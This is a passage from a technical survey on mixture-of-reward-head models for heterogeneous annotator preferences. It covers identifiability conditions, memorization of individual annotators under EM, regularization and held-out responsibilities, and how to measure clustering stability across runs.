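Separating the heads therefore raises the likelihood if, for some $h$, the sum of the annotators' squared scores exceeds the total curvature. The scores average zero at the pooled solution, since otherwise moving both heads together along $h$ would improve the fit. The condition is thus that the variance of the scores exceeds the average curvature.

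In the brevity example, we label the shorter answer as the first response and set $h_{ij}=1$. The pooled solution gives every pick a probability of 0.5, so the curvature is $0.25m$ for an annotator with $m$ comparisons. The score averages $0.3m$ for one type and $-0.3m$ for the other, with a variance of $0.16m$ within each type. The mean squared score is $0.16m+0.09m^2$, and subtracting the curvature leaves $0.09m(m-1)$.

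| Comparisons per annotator | Variance minus curvature | Growth of a small gap per full EM iteration | Advantage of the correct heads over the pooled solution, nats per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.36 times | 0.07 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 4.24 times | 1.28 |

The gain in log-likelihood from a small split is proportional to the variance minus the curvature. EM multiplies a small gap between heads by the ratio of the variance to the curvature, so in this example it separates the heads exactly when doing so raises the likelihood. With a hundred annotators making two comparisons each, the correct mixture has an expected log-likelihood advantage of only about 7 nats in total, so the data give weak evidence for it.

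The factor $m(m-1)$ is the number of ordered pairs among one annotator's $m$ comparisons. If the pooled solution predicts the right frequency for every comparison, the squared residuals cancel the curvature on average, and only products of residuals from different comparisons remain. With one comparison per annotator there are no such products, and no mixture, however far from this pooled solution, can have a higher expected likelihood.

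The condition is less useful as a test on real data. Even if all annotators are alike, the sum of $S_i^2-C_i$ varies around zero by chance, and a neural network has so many possible directions $h$ that some will look favorable.

### Two comparisons, or three?

Showing that there is more than one type takes less data than finding out what the types are. With two comparisons per annotator, the brevity data show only that the shorter answer wins 50% of the time and that a person's two picks agree 68% of the time. Both figures would be the same in a quite different population, where 30% of people pick the shorter answer 96% of the time and the other 70% pick it 30% of the time. A third comparison can separate the two populations, but it takes thousands of annotators, because the share of people who pick the shorter answer all three times is 26% in the original population and 28% in the other.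 Comparisons on varied features should help, but the two types can be hard to identify even with much more data than it takes to rule out the pooled solution.

Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many binary choices from one user. If the feature differences have full rank, the log-odds of that user's choices give a system of linear equations with a unique solution for $b$. They point out that this requires at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a large reward model. A mixture with a few types needs fewer comparisons from each annotator, because annotators of the same type share one reward function and all their comparisons help estimate it.

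### One comparison each, and how flexible the heads are

Despite the counterexample, one binary choice per annotator can be enough to identify a mixture of finitely many linear types. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, prove that such choices determine the types and their shares if no type has all-zero weights, no two types are exact opposites, and the feature differences vary over a whole region around zero. Their error bounds can get worse as two types get closer to being exact opposites, so nearly opposite tastes are still a practical problem.

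The shape of the curve that relates feature differences to choices can distinguish a collapsed fit from a correct one. If half the annotators have a weight of 2 on some feature and half have 0.5, people pick the response with one more unit of it 75% of the time and the response with three more units 91% of the time. A single linear head that matches the 75% predicts 97% for three units. The average of a steep logistic curve and a shallow one isn't a logistic curve, so a single linear head can't fit it exactly.

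A single neural reward head can often reproduce the choice frequencies of a mixed population. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which one Bradley–Terry reward function can do this. For each prompt, the odds of choosing $y$ over $y'$ must equal $g(x,y)/g(x,y')$ for some positive function $g$. Some $g$ always satisfies this when each prompt has only one pair of responses. If each annotator also makes only one choice, a sufficiently flexible single head fits the data as well as any mixture, even when a linear model could have told the annotator types apart.

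More responses per prompt can restore some of the information. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time, and therefore A to C 99% of the time, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A single reward function that matched those two rates would predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%, so no single function can fit all three rates, however flexible it is.

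*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that five responses are enough to identify two Bradley–Terry types from anonymous comparisons, where there is no record of who made each one. Four responses are too few because they give only six pairwise frequencies for seven unknowns, which are three free rewards for each type and the mixture weight. Five responses give ten frequencies for nine unknowns. The proof treats these as a system of polynomial equations and uses computer algebra to check the number of solutions at one set of parameters. The result then follows for almost all others.

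Fang and colleagues define strict identifiability as having a unique solution, up to label permutation, for every admissible set of parameters. Generic identifiability requires this only for "almost all" parameters, which allows exceptions that make up a set of measure zero. A mixture of two equally common, opposite types is one such exception, because all ten frequencies are then 50%.

The theorem concerns one fixed set of responses. A typical preference dataset has thousands of prompts with two responses each, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to a neural reward model. Even with five responses per prompt, anonymous comparisons would identify a separate pair of types for each prompt. If the types are equally common, we can match them across prompts from anonymous comparisons only if the reward functions have some regularity across prompts. Several comparisons from the same annotator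 link the types across prompts directly.

### Choices among three options

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each annotator for a favorite among three responses instead of two. In the linear model, one such choice per annotator identifies the whole distribution of $b$ if there are unlimited annotators and three conditions hold. The distribution's moments must not grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal distributions and all bounded ones satisfy). The response features must vary over an open region that includes zero. An annotator's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses that annotator sees.

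The theorem comes from economics. Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved it for consumers choosing among products. Set the features of all options but one to zero. With $n$ options, a person with weights $b$ picks the remaining one with probability

$$\frac{e^{a}}{n-1+e^{a}},\qquad a=b^\top\psi.$$

The $l$-th derivative of the population's choice frequency with respect to $\psi$, taken at $\psi=0$, gives the $l$-th moments of $b$ multiplied by the $l$-th derivative of this expression at $a=0$. With two options, the expression is the logistic function, whose even derivatives at zero all vanish, so the averages of $b$ and $b^3$ can be recovered from the data but the average of $b^2$ cannot. If a population is split evenly between $b$ and $-b$, its odd moments are all zero, and these derivatives can't distinguish it from a population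 where everyone is indifferent. With three options, none of the derivatives vanishes, so every moment can be recovered, and the moments determine the distribution under the Carleman condition.

A distribution can be identified and still be hard to estimate. Bajari and colleagues warn that the problem may be ill-posed, meaning that very different distributions of $b$ can produce nearly the same choice frequencies. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, for a continuous distribution, the share of people whose weights lie below a given value is only irregularly identified. Estimates of that share therefore can't converge at the usual rate, where four times the data halves the error. A small number of distinct types should be easier to estimate.

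The linear assumption is a bigger obstacle for neural heads. Suppose the annotators from the brevity example choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, spaced one unit apart in brevity. Those who like brevity pick them about 76%, 19% and 5% of the time, and the other half do the reverse, so the population's shares are about 40%, 19% and 40%. The best fit from a single head that is linear in brevity gives each answer a third, and this mismatch reveals the mixture. A single neural head can match the population's shares exactly by giving the short and long answers equal rewards and the medium one about 0.75 less. Its rewards then rank the medium answer last, although neither type of annotator does.

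A full ranking of the three answers would expose the mistake. Among people who put the short answer first, 76% put the medium one ahead of the long one, while the single head predicts 32%. A ranking records several choices by the same person, so it provides the same kind of information as repeated comparisons. This agrees with the *MoPLEx* experiment, in which fitting to longer rankings recovered groups that fitting to pairs had not. For linear rewards, *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves that two Plackett–Luce types (the extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings) are identifiable up to label permutation. The result requires at least four responses, features of full rank, and complete rankings from some of the annotators. The paper leaves open whether it extends to three or more types.

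### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested binary against three-way choices on MPI, a set of 990 phrases that each describe one of five personality traits with a score of $-1$, 0 or 1. They gave simulated annotators one of three personalities, with weights on the traits of

$$P_1=(3,0,2,0,-2.5),\quad P_2=-P_1,\quad P_3=(0,2,0,2,0).$$

The three types made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. Each annotator made a single choice. As in the opinion-poll experiment, a mixture's accuracy on each type is the accuracy of the head that best suited that type.

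| Model | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture, binary choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Compared with binary choices, three-way choices gained 6.9 points for $P_1$ and 3.4 for $P_2$, the opposed pair, but lost 1.7 points for $P_3$. The single model did better than both on $P_3$, which makes sense because the opposed types cancel out and leave $P_3$'s taste as the only consistent signal. In the binary data, the share of people who pick the first of two phrases is $0.3+0.4\,\sigma(P_3^\top u)$, whatever $P_1$ is. A mixture could in principle learn from this that only 40% of people share $P_3$'s taste, but not what the other 60% want.

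Three-way choices gave better results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. An annotator who picks a favorite from three options prefers it to two alternatives, so each annotator supplied more information as well as a different kind. The trait scores take only three values, so they don't meet the theorem's condition that features vary over an open region, and Bajari and colleagues note that their arguments rely on continuous features. For the opposed types, the three-way mixture closed only about a quarter of the gap between the single model and the models trained on known types. The models trained on known types had more data as well as the labels, so we can't tell from the remaining gap how much of the problem is missing information and how much is training.

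### Average reward needs repeated choices too

A developer who wants one system for everybody may care only about which response has the highest average reward across people, not about the types themselves. But Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that once there are two types, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. They credit earlier versions of the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues and to Procaccia and colleagues.

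Two populations with different average rewards can produce the same data when each person makes one anonymous choice. Suppose that in the first, everyone picks A over B 52% of the time, so A's average reward is higher by 0.08. In the second, 80% of people pick A 64% of the time and the other 20% pick it 4% of the time. A's overall share is still 52%, but B's average reward is higher by 0.18 because the smaller group strongly dislikes A.

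Shirali and colleagues propose pairing each comparison with another by the same user. They use these pairs to estimate how much the reward gap varies between users, then correct the DPO loss accordingly. The correction is only approximate, but it uses the same information as the splitting condition.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how much repetition it takes to rank AI models exactly without assuming that users fall into types. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' average utilities, each sampled user may have to compare the same pair on the same task on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ times, and no method can lower that order in the worst case. A naive average of maximum-likelihood estimates takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions, because estimates from few comparisons are biased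 and adding users doesn't remove the bias. Such repetition is rare in practice. In the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, Aiyer and Shao count 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all tasks.

### More heads than types

Collapse can be correct when the model has more heads than the population has types. Suppose the population has two types and the model has five heads. If the types are identifiable, a fit that matches the choice frequencies exactly must put all its weight on the two true reward functions. The three surplus heads must then copy one of the two or have a mixture weight of zero. For linear rewards, this follows from the theorem of Li, Zhang and Bing, which rules out any other mixture with the same frequencies, with any number of components. More data would only make the redundancy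 more exact. The division of weight among copies is arbitrary, so two copies of a type with a 50% share could have weights of 25% each or of 49% and 1%.

Redundant heads can slow training. Li, Zhang and Bing cite a result on Gaussian mixtures in which several components fit a single true Gaussian. The upper bound on the likelihood gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. But extra components can also prevent bad local solutions. For the linear logistic mixture, Li, Zhang and Bing prove that with enough randomly initialized components, gradient steps on the components and exact updates of the weights reach the highest attainable likelihood with high probability. The number of components needed depends on the data, so the theorem does not give a practical way to choose $K$.

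With a finite sample, surplus heads rarely stay redundant, because an extra head can fit chance patterns in a few annotators' choices. The best attainable training likelihood never falls as $K$ grows, and fitting these patterns usually raises it.

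## How do heads come to memorize individual annotators?

Memorization comes from a feedback loop opposite to the one that causes starvation. Once a head has fitted every label from its one or two annotators, the next E-step compares the heads on those same labels. The memorizing head fits them far better than the others, so the E-step assigns the annotators to it again and it trains on the same labels.

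### How the assignment locks in

Suppose an annotator has given 20 labels, and a head that has memorized them gives each one a probability close to 1. A second head gives each label a probability of 0.8, or $0.8^{20}=0.012$ for the whole set, so the odds favor the memorizing head by about 87 to 1. If the labels are random, there is nothing to learn, and a head that gives each label a probability of 0.5 gives the whole set a probability of $0.5^{20}$. The odds then favor the memorizing head by about a million to one.

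Even the correct head would usually trail the memorizing head by more than 87 to 1 in likelihood. An annotator who follows their type's preferences 80% of the time goes against them in about four choices out of 20, and the correct head gives each of those four a probability of 0.2. Its log-likelihood is then $16\ln 0.8+4\ln 0.2=-10.0$, so the memorizing head leads by about 22,000 to 1.

Once a head has memorized one annotator, the model rarely assigns others to it. If the head's rewards for two responses differ by 5, it gives the lower-reward response a 0.7% chance of being chosen, and each such choice lowers the annotator's log-likelihood under that head by about 5 nats. A few of these disagreements are enough for the model to assign the annotator to a different head, so the first head's membership hardly changes.

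Under soft assignment, the mixture weights partly counteract memorization, while hard assignment without mixture weights has no such safeguard. A head with one annotator in a thousand has a weight of about 0.001, a 500-to-1 disadvantage against a head with half the population. That would overturn odds of 87 to 1 in favor of the memorizing head, but it only reduces 22,000 to 1 to 44 to 1. In this example the memorizing head gains half a nat over the correct head with every label, so a longer record strengthens the lock-in as long as the head can still fit all of it. With 8 labels per annotator, as in one of the test settings in *CoPL* (2025), a method for personalizing reward models, the lead before weighting would be only 55 to 1.

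*Strategies for Model Training and Adaptation Based on Data Dependency Control* (Shinozaki and Furui, 2011) describes the same loop in speech recognition. A recognizer transcribes a speaker's recordings, adapts to its own transcripts, and transcribes the same recordings again. Once the model is biased toward a particular sample, each iteration strengthens both the bias and the transcription errors.

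### Reward margins without a limit

A memorizing head also becomes more and more confident. Let $u_j$ be the features of the chosen response in comparison $j$ minus those of the rejected one. A linear head with weights $w$ then has a reward margin of $w^\top u_j$. The comparisons are separable if some $w$ makes every margin positive. Multiplying that $w$ by a constant $c$ gives a loss of

$$\sum_j \log\!\big(1+e^{-c\,w^\top u_j}\big),$$

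which keeps falling toward zero as $c$ grows but never reaches it. The loss therefore has no finite minimum, and the margins grow for as long as training continues. They grow slowly, because the gradient from a comparison shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{margin}}$. For a linear head, going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as much training.

Such confidence leads to high loss on new data. A head that gives its preferred responses a probability of 0.99 but is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 1.85 nats per new comparison, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5.

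Gaussian mixtures have a better-known version of this problem. If one component is centered on a single data point and its variance shrinks to zero, the density at that point and the likelihood of the whole dataset both go to infinity. *Gaussian Mixture Models for Blended Photometric Redshifts* (2019), which uses such mixtures to estimate the distances of galaxies, warns that with enough components, each one covers a single sample. It concludes that the fitting procedure need not reach the global maximum of the likelihood, because the parameters there would overfit.

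The parameters go to infinity both when a head memorizes an annotator and when a Gaussian mixture component collapses onto one point. Only the Gaussian mixture's likelihood also grows without limit, even with just two components. In a preference mixture, no set of choices can have a probability above 1, so memorizing an annotator with 20 labels gains at most 13.9 nats over a coin toss. A head that captures a real type usually gains more than one that memorizes a person. In the brevity example with ten comparisons each, two correct heads beat the pooled solution by 1.28 nats per annotator, or 128 nats for a hundred annotators. Memorization is therefore usually a bad local solution that better training could avoid, unless there are more heads than types.

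### How many heads does the likelihood favor?

Nonparametric maximum likelihood searches over all distributions of reward weights instead of fixing the number of types $K$. Li, Zhang and Bing study it for linear logistic mixtures with one response per hidden set of weights. The likelihood may have no maximum, because the best-fitting weights may grow without bound, as in the separable case. They therefore cap the length of the weight vectors, which guarantees a maximum with at most $n+1$ distinct types for $n$ responses. The fitted probabilities of the observed choices are unique, but different mixtures may produce them, so even the exact maximum may not determine the number of types.

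With several labels per annotator, the likelihood depends on one number for each of the $N$ annotators, namely the probability of that person's whole record. The same argument then gives at most $N+1$ types, however many labels each person provides. It also gives a condition for when an extra head pays. Let $L_i$ be the probability that the current mixture gives to annotator $i$'s record, and $L_i(r)$ the probability under a new reward function $r$. Moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ to the new head changes the average log-likelihood by approximately

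$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{L_i(r)}{L_i}-1\right).$$

A head $r$ that memorizes annotator $i$ has $L_i(r)\approx1$. Adding it to the mixture raises the likelihood whenever $1/L_i$ exceeds the number of annotators $N$, even if the head gives everyone else's labels a probability of zero. Here $L_i$ is the likelihood of annotator $i$'s labels under the current mixture. With one annotator type and one correct head, $1/L_i$ is about 22,000 for a typical annotator with 20 labels, so memorizing that person raises the likelihood in any dataset with fewer than about 22,000 annotators.

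Now let $K$ rise to the number of annotators. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two equally common types and each gives 20 labels with the same 80% consistency. Under the true mixture, the average negative log-likelihood of one person's labels is 10.7 nats, of which 10.0 come from noisy choices and 0.7 from not knowing the person's type. With 1,000 heads of weight 0.001, each memorizing one person's labels, the average is $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats. The memorizing model's total is about 3,800 nats lower, but it has learned little that would predict anyone's next choice.

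The number of heads needed to memorize all the annotations depends on whether annotators judge the same comparisons. If they all do, no single head can fit two people who disagree, and the likelihood favors roughly one fully flexible head for each distinct set of answers. If no two annotators share a comparison, one sufficiently flexible head can fit everybody. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries, falls into the second case. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) had to add simulated annotations to it because its users and prompts did not overlap.

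Extra components can also be harmless. In simulations with eight true types, Li, Zhang and Bing used cross-validation to choose between 2 and 64 components. This gave more than eight in 47 of 50 runs with three features, and in 46 of 50 with fifty features. However, each hidden set of weights produced only one response, so there were no individual records to memorize, and a cap on the length of the weight vectors kept the margins small. With fifty features, cross-validation chose a cap of 1 in 37 runs, although the true vectors could be up to 3 long, so strong shrinkage evidently predicted better than a cap large enough to allow the true weights.

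### Accuracy on new comparisons and new annotators

Researchers have tested the limiting case of one reward function per annotator mostly in personalized reward models. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) distinguish intra-user generalization, which is predicting new choices by annotators in the training data, from inter-user generalization, which is predicting other people's choices.

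Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, measured both on PRISM and on Reddit TLDR, a set of comparisons between summaries. PRISM users had about six conversations each, half of which were used for training. For TLDR, the table gives the version with 100 training labels per user. New users supplied a few labels before the test. PAL describes each user by weights on a few prototype preferences, so it is the closest of these methods to a mixture. LoRe learns separate weights for each user on shared reward functions. Meta reward modeling (MRM), which Cai and colleagues propose, also gives each user such weights, but learns a common starting point from which they can adapt in one step.

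| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | TLDR, training users | TLDR, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

PAL and LoRe predict new choices on PRISM less accurately than a single model that ignores who is choosing, even for users they trained on. When Cai and colleagues trained MRM's weights separately for each user, its accuracy also fell below the single model's, to 63.1% for both groups. They attribute such losses to overfitting on sparse feedback. That is plausible, and consistent with LoRe doing better than the single model on TLDR, where each user has more labels. But they don't report training accuracy, so poor optimization could also be partly responsible. MRM's advantage is small. The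 table shows the version built on the older of two pretrained reward models, and using the newer one added at most about a point.

The differences are larger with simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 users, each with two randomly chosen traits such as a preference for short responses, and had a language model label 100 comparisons for each. Their method, PReF, expresses a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared functions. It scored 77% on new users after 5 answers and 85% after 20, while PAL went from 56% to 61%. (These scores are labeled AUC, a measure of how well rewards separate chosen from rejected responses, in the text but win rates in the table's caption.) A separate reward model for each user did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. The users were combinations of a few shared traits, which suits a method that learns shared functions.

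More labels from the same people don't remove the error on new people. For a fixed model and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Barreto and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss and the loss on the whole population differ by at most

$$\frac{1}{3N}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gN\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{m}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

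Here $N$ is the number of annotators and $m$ the number of comparisons from each. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss within an annotator, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of average losses between annotators. As $m$ grows, the first variance term vanishes but the second remains. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest with one comparison per annotator. A mixture can't use this design, because it needs several comparisons from each annotator to find the types.

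### Computing responsibilities on held-out comparisons

The most direct way to break the loop is to compute each responsibility on labels that the head hasn't trained on. Suppose an annotator's labels are coin tosses, and a head has memorized 20 of them and gives its preferred responses a probability of 0.99. Its log loss on the next 20 labels will be about 46 nats, compared with 14 for a head that gives every response a probability of 0.5. The memorizing head, which led by a million to one on the labels it trained on, is therefore 32 nats behind on the new ones.

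This idea is older than neural reward models. *Hierarchical Non-Emitting Markov Models* describes a language model so expressive that any maximum likelihood fit will overfit, and gives a traditional remedy called cross-estimation. Cross-estimation repeatedly splits the data into two blocks, sets the model's transition probabilities on one, and optimizes the mixing parameters on the other. Shinozaki and Ostendorf (2006), in *Cross-validation EM Algorithm for Robust Parameter Estimation*, divide the data into several folds and run the E-step on each fold with a model trained on the others. On artificial data, Gaussian mixtures fitted this way overfit less than those fitted with ordinary EM. On Mandarin broadcast news, a speech recognizer's error rate fell from 18.9% to 18.4%.

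For a reward mixture, let $p_k^{(-f)}$ be the probability from a copy of head $k$ that trains without fold $f$. If $f(j)$ is the fold that contains comparison $j$, the held-out responsibility is

$$\gamma_{ik}\propto \eta_k\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}p_k^{(-f(j))}(i,j).$$

Shinozaki and Ostendorf's version takes about as much computation as ordinary EM, because a Gaussian component depends on a few sums over the data, and one fold's contribution can be subtracted from them. Neural heads don't allow this subtraction, so five folds mean training five copies of every head. A neural head also starts each M-step from its previous parameters and can retain labels it saw many iterations ago. The folds therefore have to stay fixed throughout training, and a copy must never train on its own held-out fold. Reshuffling the folds at every iteration is harmless when each M-step starts afresh, but with neural heads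 it could put labels a copy has already memorized into its held-out fold.

A method that needs less compute trains on half of each annotator's comparisons and computes responsibilities on the other half, but the assignments are less certain. In the earlier example of heads that give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the better head's responsibility would be 0.86 with ten comparisons instead of 0.97 with twenty.

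Splitting by comparison still lets an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes have their own head, provided it predicts the held-out half of their choices. Holding out whole annotators is stricter, because an annotator then stays with a head only if the head could have learned their taste from other people. In both cases, copies of the same comparison have to go in the same fold if a head could otherwise train on one copy and be scored on another.

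Assignments can also account for how little is known about each person. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) estimate a linear reward for each user, with a confidence interval based on the direction in which that user's data are least informative. A threshold then determines which users are similar enough to pool. In their error bound, more pooling reduces noise but adds bias from users with different tastes. In their tests, the gap between the resulting choices and the best ones was 61% smaller than with k-means clustering.

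### Limiting what a head can fit

Early stopping ends training before the margins grow large. In EM, it can apply within each M-step and across iterations. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), which estimates events that have happened but not yet been reported, uses a separate validation set for each. For a reward mixture, the validation loss should also be computed for each head. If one annotator in a thousand has a memorizing head, and that head's average loss on new comparisons is 1.85 nats instead of 0.50, the overall validation loss rises by only about 0.001.

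Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to a head's loss, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights even when the comparisons are separable. It also penalizes memorization more than a consistent preference. Suppose a head is trained on 20 comparisons whose feature differences have length one, with $\lambda=1$ and a loss summed over comparisons. If the comparisons differ in only one feature and the annotator always favors it, one weight serves all 20, and the best head gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 0.89. If the feature differences are all at right angles, the head needs a separate weight for each label, and the probability reaches only 0.60. The likelihood of all 20 labels is then about 37 times what it would be under a head that gives every choice a probability of 0.5. Without weight decay, that ratio could approach a million. Because the loss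 is summed, the penalty is relatively stronger for a head with 20 labels than for one with 2,000. Averaging the loss over each head's own labels would remove that difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues add a similar penalty on each user's weights. Without it, accuracy varied more across ten training runs on the same data. The penalty also fixes the scale, since doubling the shared functions and halving the user weights leaves every reward unchanged.

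A smaller head can fit fewer label patterns. For 20 comparisons with feature differences in general position, a linear head with ten weights can perfectly fit random labels half the time, and one with six weights only 3% of the time. Small heads can still be accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six shared functions on PRISM with 40 labels per user, and Cai and colleagues saw no noticeable gain beyond two. In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and the volunteers then preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time.

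These small heads depend on a shared network that supplies useful features. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, reports that separate heads scale poorly when each annotator has few labels, while shared representations can handle thousands of annotators. Barreto and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both freeze the shared features before fitting a new person, so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns. Even with frozen features, a head with thousands of inputs can memorize an annotator, and so can a small head if the encoder keeps training on the same labels. MRM handles the second problem by fitting a user's weights on 10% of that user's training data and updating the shared functions according to how well those weights predict the other 90%.

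Sharing parameters can help in other neural mixtures too. In *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019) note that fully separate components may overfit more because the number of parameters grows with the number of components. Their shared version adds only one learned vector per component. They also warn about dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Dropout noise in the E-step, which computes responsibilities, made their mixtures ignore the component altogether, so they used dropout only in the M-step.

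## Why do the types change between runs, and which checks expose a bad fit?

Two runs of the same mixture usually number their heads differently. This label permutation is harmless, unlike a change in the groups of annotators that share a head.

### The K! numberings of one model

The mixture likelihood sums over heads, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. $K$ distinct heads can therefore be numbered in $K!$ ways (24 for four heads), all with exactly the same likelihood. Statisticians call this label switching and knew about it long before neural reward models. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) lists it among the practical problems of iterative fitting. *label.switching* (2015) describes software for Bayesian sampling, where the numbering can change during a run.

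Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, argues that the labels are part of the notation, not the model. The data can determine only the mixing distribution, which for a reward mixture is a list of reward functions with the share of the population that holds each. We can estimate what share of people hold a reward function that favors short answers, but "the reward function of type 1" need not refer to the same function in different fits.

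Averaging head 1 over several runs is a mistake. Suppose every run correctly finds the two types from the brevity example, with weights of 1.39 and $-1.39$, but in random order. The average of head 1 then approaches zero, which describes an indifferent annotator, although neither type is indifferent.

### How runs come to group people differently

Some runs differ because they stopped at different local optima. K-means assigns each data point only to the nearest of $K$ centers. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) shows that when the clusters are well separated, the result depends essentially on how many initial centers lie in each true cluster. If $K$ centers start at random points from $K$ equally common clusters, the chance that each cluster gets exactly one center is $K!/K^K$. This is 22% for three clusters, 9% for four and 4% for five, so most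 random starts leave at least one cluster without a center, and which cluster that is can vary between runs.

*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* shows that, in the mixtures it analyzes, the share of random starts that end in a bad solution approaches one exponentially fast as the number of components grows. The likelihood of a bad solution can be arbitrarily far below that of the best one, and in that case comparing final likelihoods shows which run is better. If the likelihood is flat, many solutions fit equally well, so the comparison can't distinguish them, and which one a run reaches depends on the random seed.

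Preferences may also vary continuously, without distinct types. Chidambaram and colleagues think this is most likely the case for real annotators, and defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. Suppose annotators differ in how much they value brevity and friendliness, and their weights on the two lie evenly around a circle. A model with two heads cuts the circle in half, and by symmetry every diameter is an equally good cut. One run may separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, while the next separates people who like friendly answers from people who like formal ones. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) gives a similar example in which the data have four real clusters but $K$ is 2, so the algorithm may divide them horizontally on one sample and vertically on another.

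The result can be stable across runs even when annotators' preferences vary continuously. If annotators differ only in how much they like brevity, two heads will split the range near the middle on every run, even though there is no gap there between two kinds of people.

### Comparing the groups from two runs

To compare two runs, one first has to match their heads. Let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be annotator $i$'s head in each run. The minimal matching distance, which von Luxburg considers the most convenient measure for theory, is the share of annotators who still differ under the best renumbering $\pi$:

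$$d=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{z_i\neq\pi(z_i')\}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best renumbering without trying all $K!$ of them.

This distance is misleading when one head has nearly everybody. Suppose each of two runs puts 97 annotators in one head and three in another, but not the same three. The best matching agrees on 94% of annotators, although the runs have nothing in common about who is unusual. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of annotators in head $a$ of the first run and head $b$ of the second, with row totals $s_a$ and column totals $t_b$. Then

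$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}\binom{n_{ab}}{2}-E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_a\binom{s_a}{2}+\sum_b\binom{t_b}{2}\Big]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_a\binom{s_a}{2}\sum_b\binom{t_b}{2}}{\binom N2}.$$

The first sum counts pairs of annotators who share a head in both runs, and $E$ is the number expected from random groups of the same sizes. *The Curved Exponential Family of Cylindrical Distributions* (2026) notes that the index equals 1 for identical groups under any numbering, is about 0 for chance agreement, and works even if the runs have different numbers of groups. It is $-0.03$ in the example with three unusual annotators, and 0.64 when two heads have 50 annotators each and five from each switch to the other.

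The adjusted Rand index (ARI) can be misleading when a run has collapsed. If one run assigns everyone to one head and the other doesn't, the ARI is exactly 0. If both do, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which software often reports as perfect agreement.

*Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, gives an example of a full protocol. It measures restart stability as the mean adjusted Rand index between the main solution and 300 runs from random starts. It also clusters 1,000 random subsamples, each with 80% of the visitors, and records how often each pair of visitors is grouped together when both are in the subsample. The restarts test whether the groups depend on the algorithm's starting point, and the subsamples also test whether they depend on which visitors are in the data. For annotators, the same pairwise record would also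 show which people don't consistently fall into one group.

Few developers could run 300 restarts of a neural mixture. One DPO run took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. If that run covers one head in one EM iteration, then a fit with four heads and five iterations takes five hours, and 300 restarts would take two months. Five or ten restarts are more realistic. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, enough to see whether the groups are roughly the same each time.

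### Comparing heads by the choices they predict

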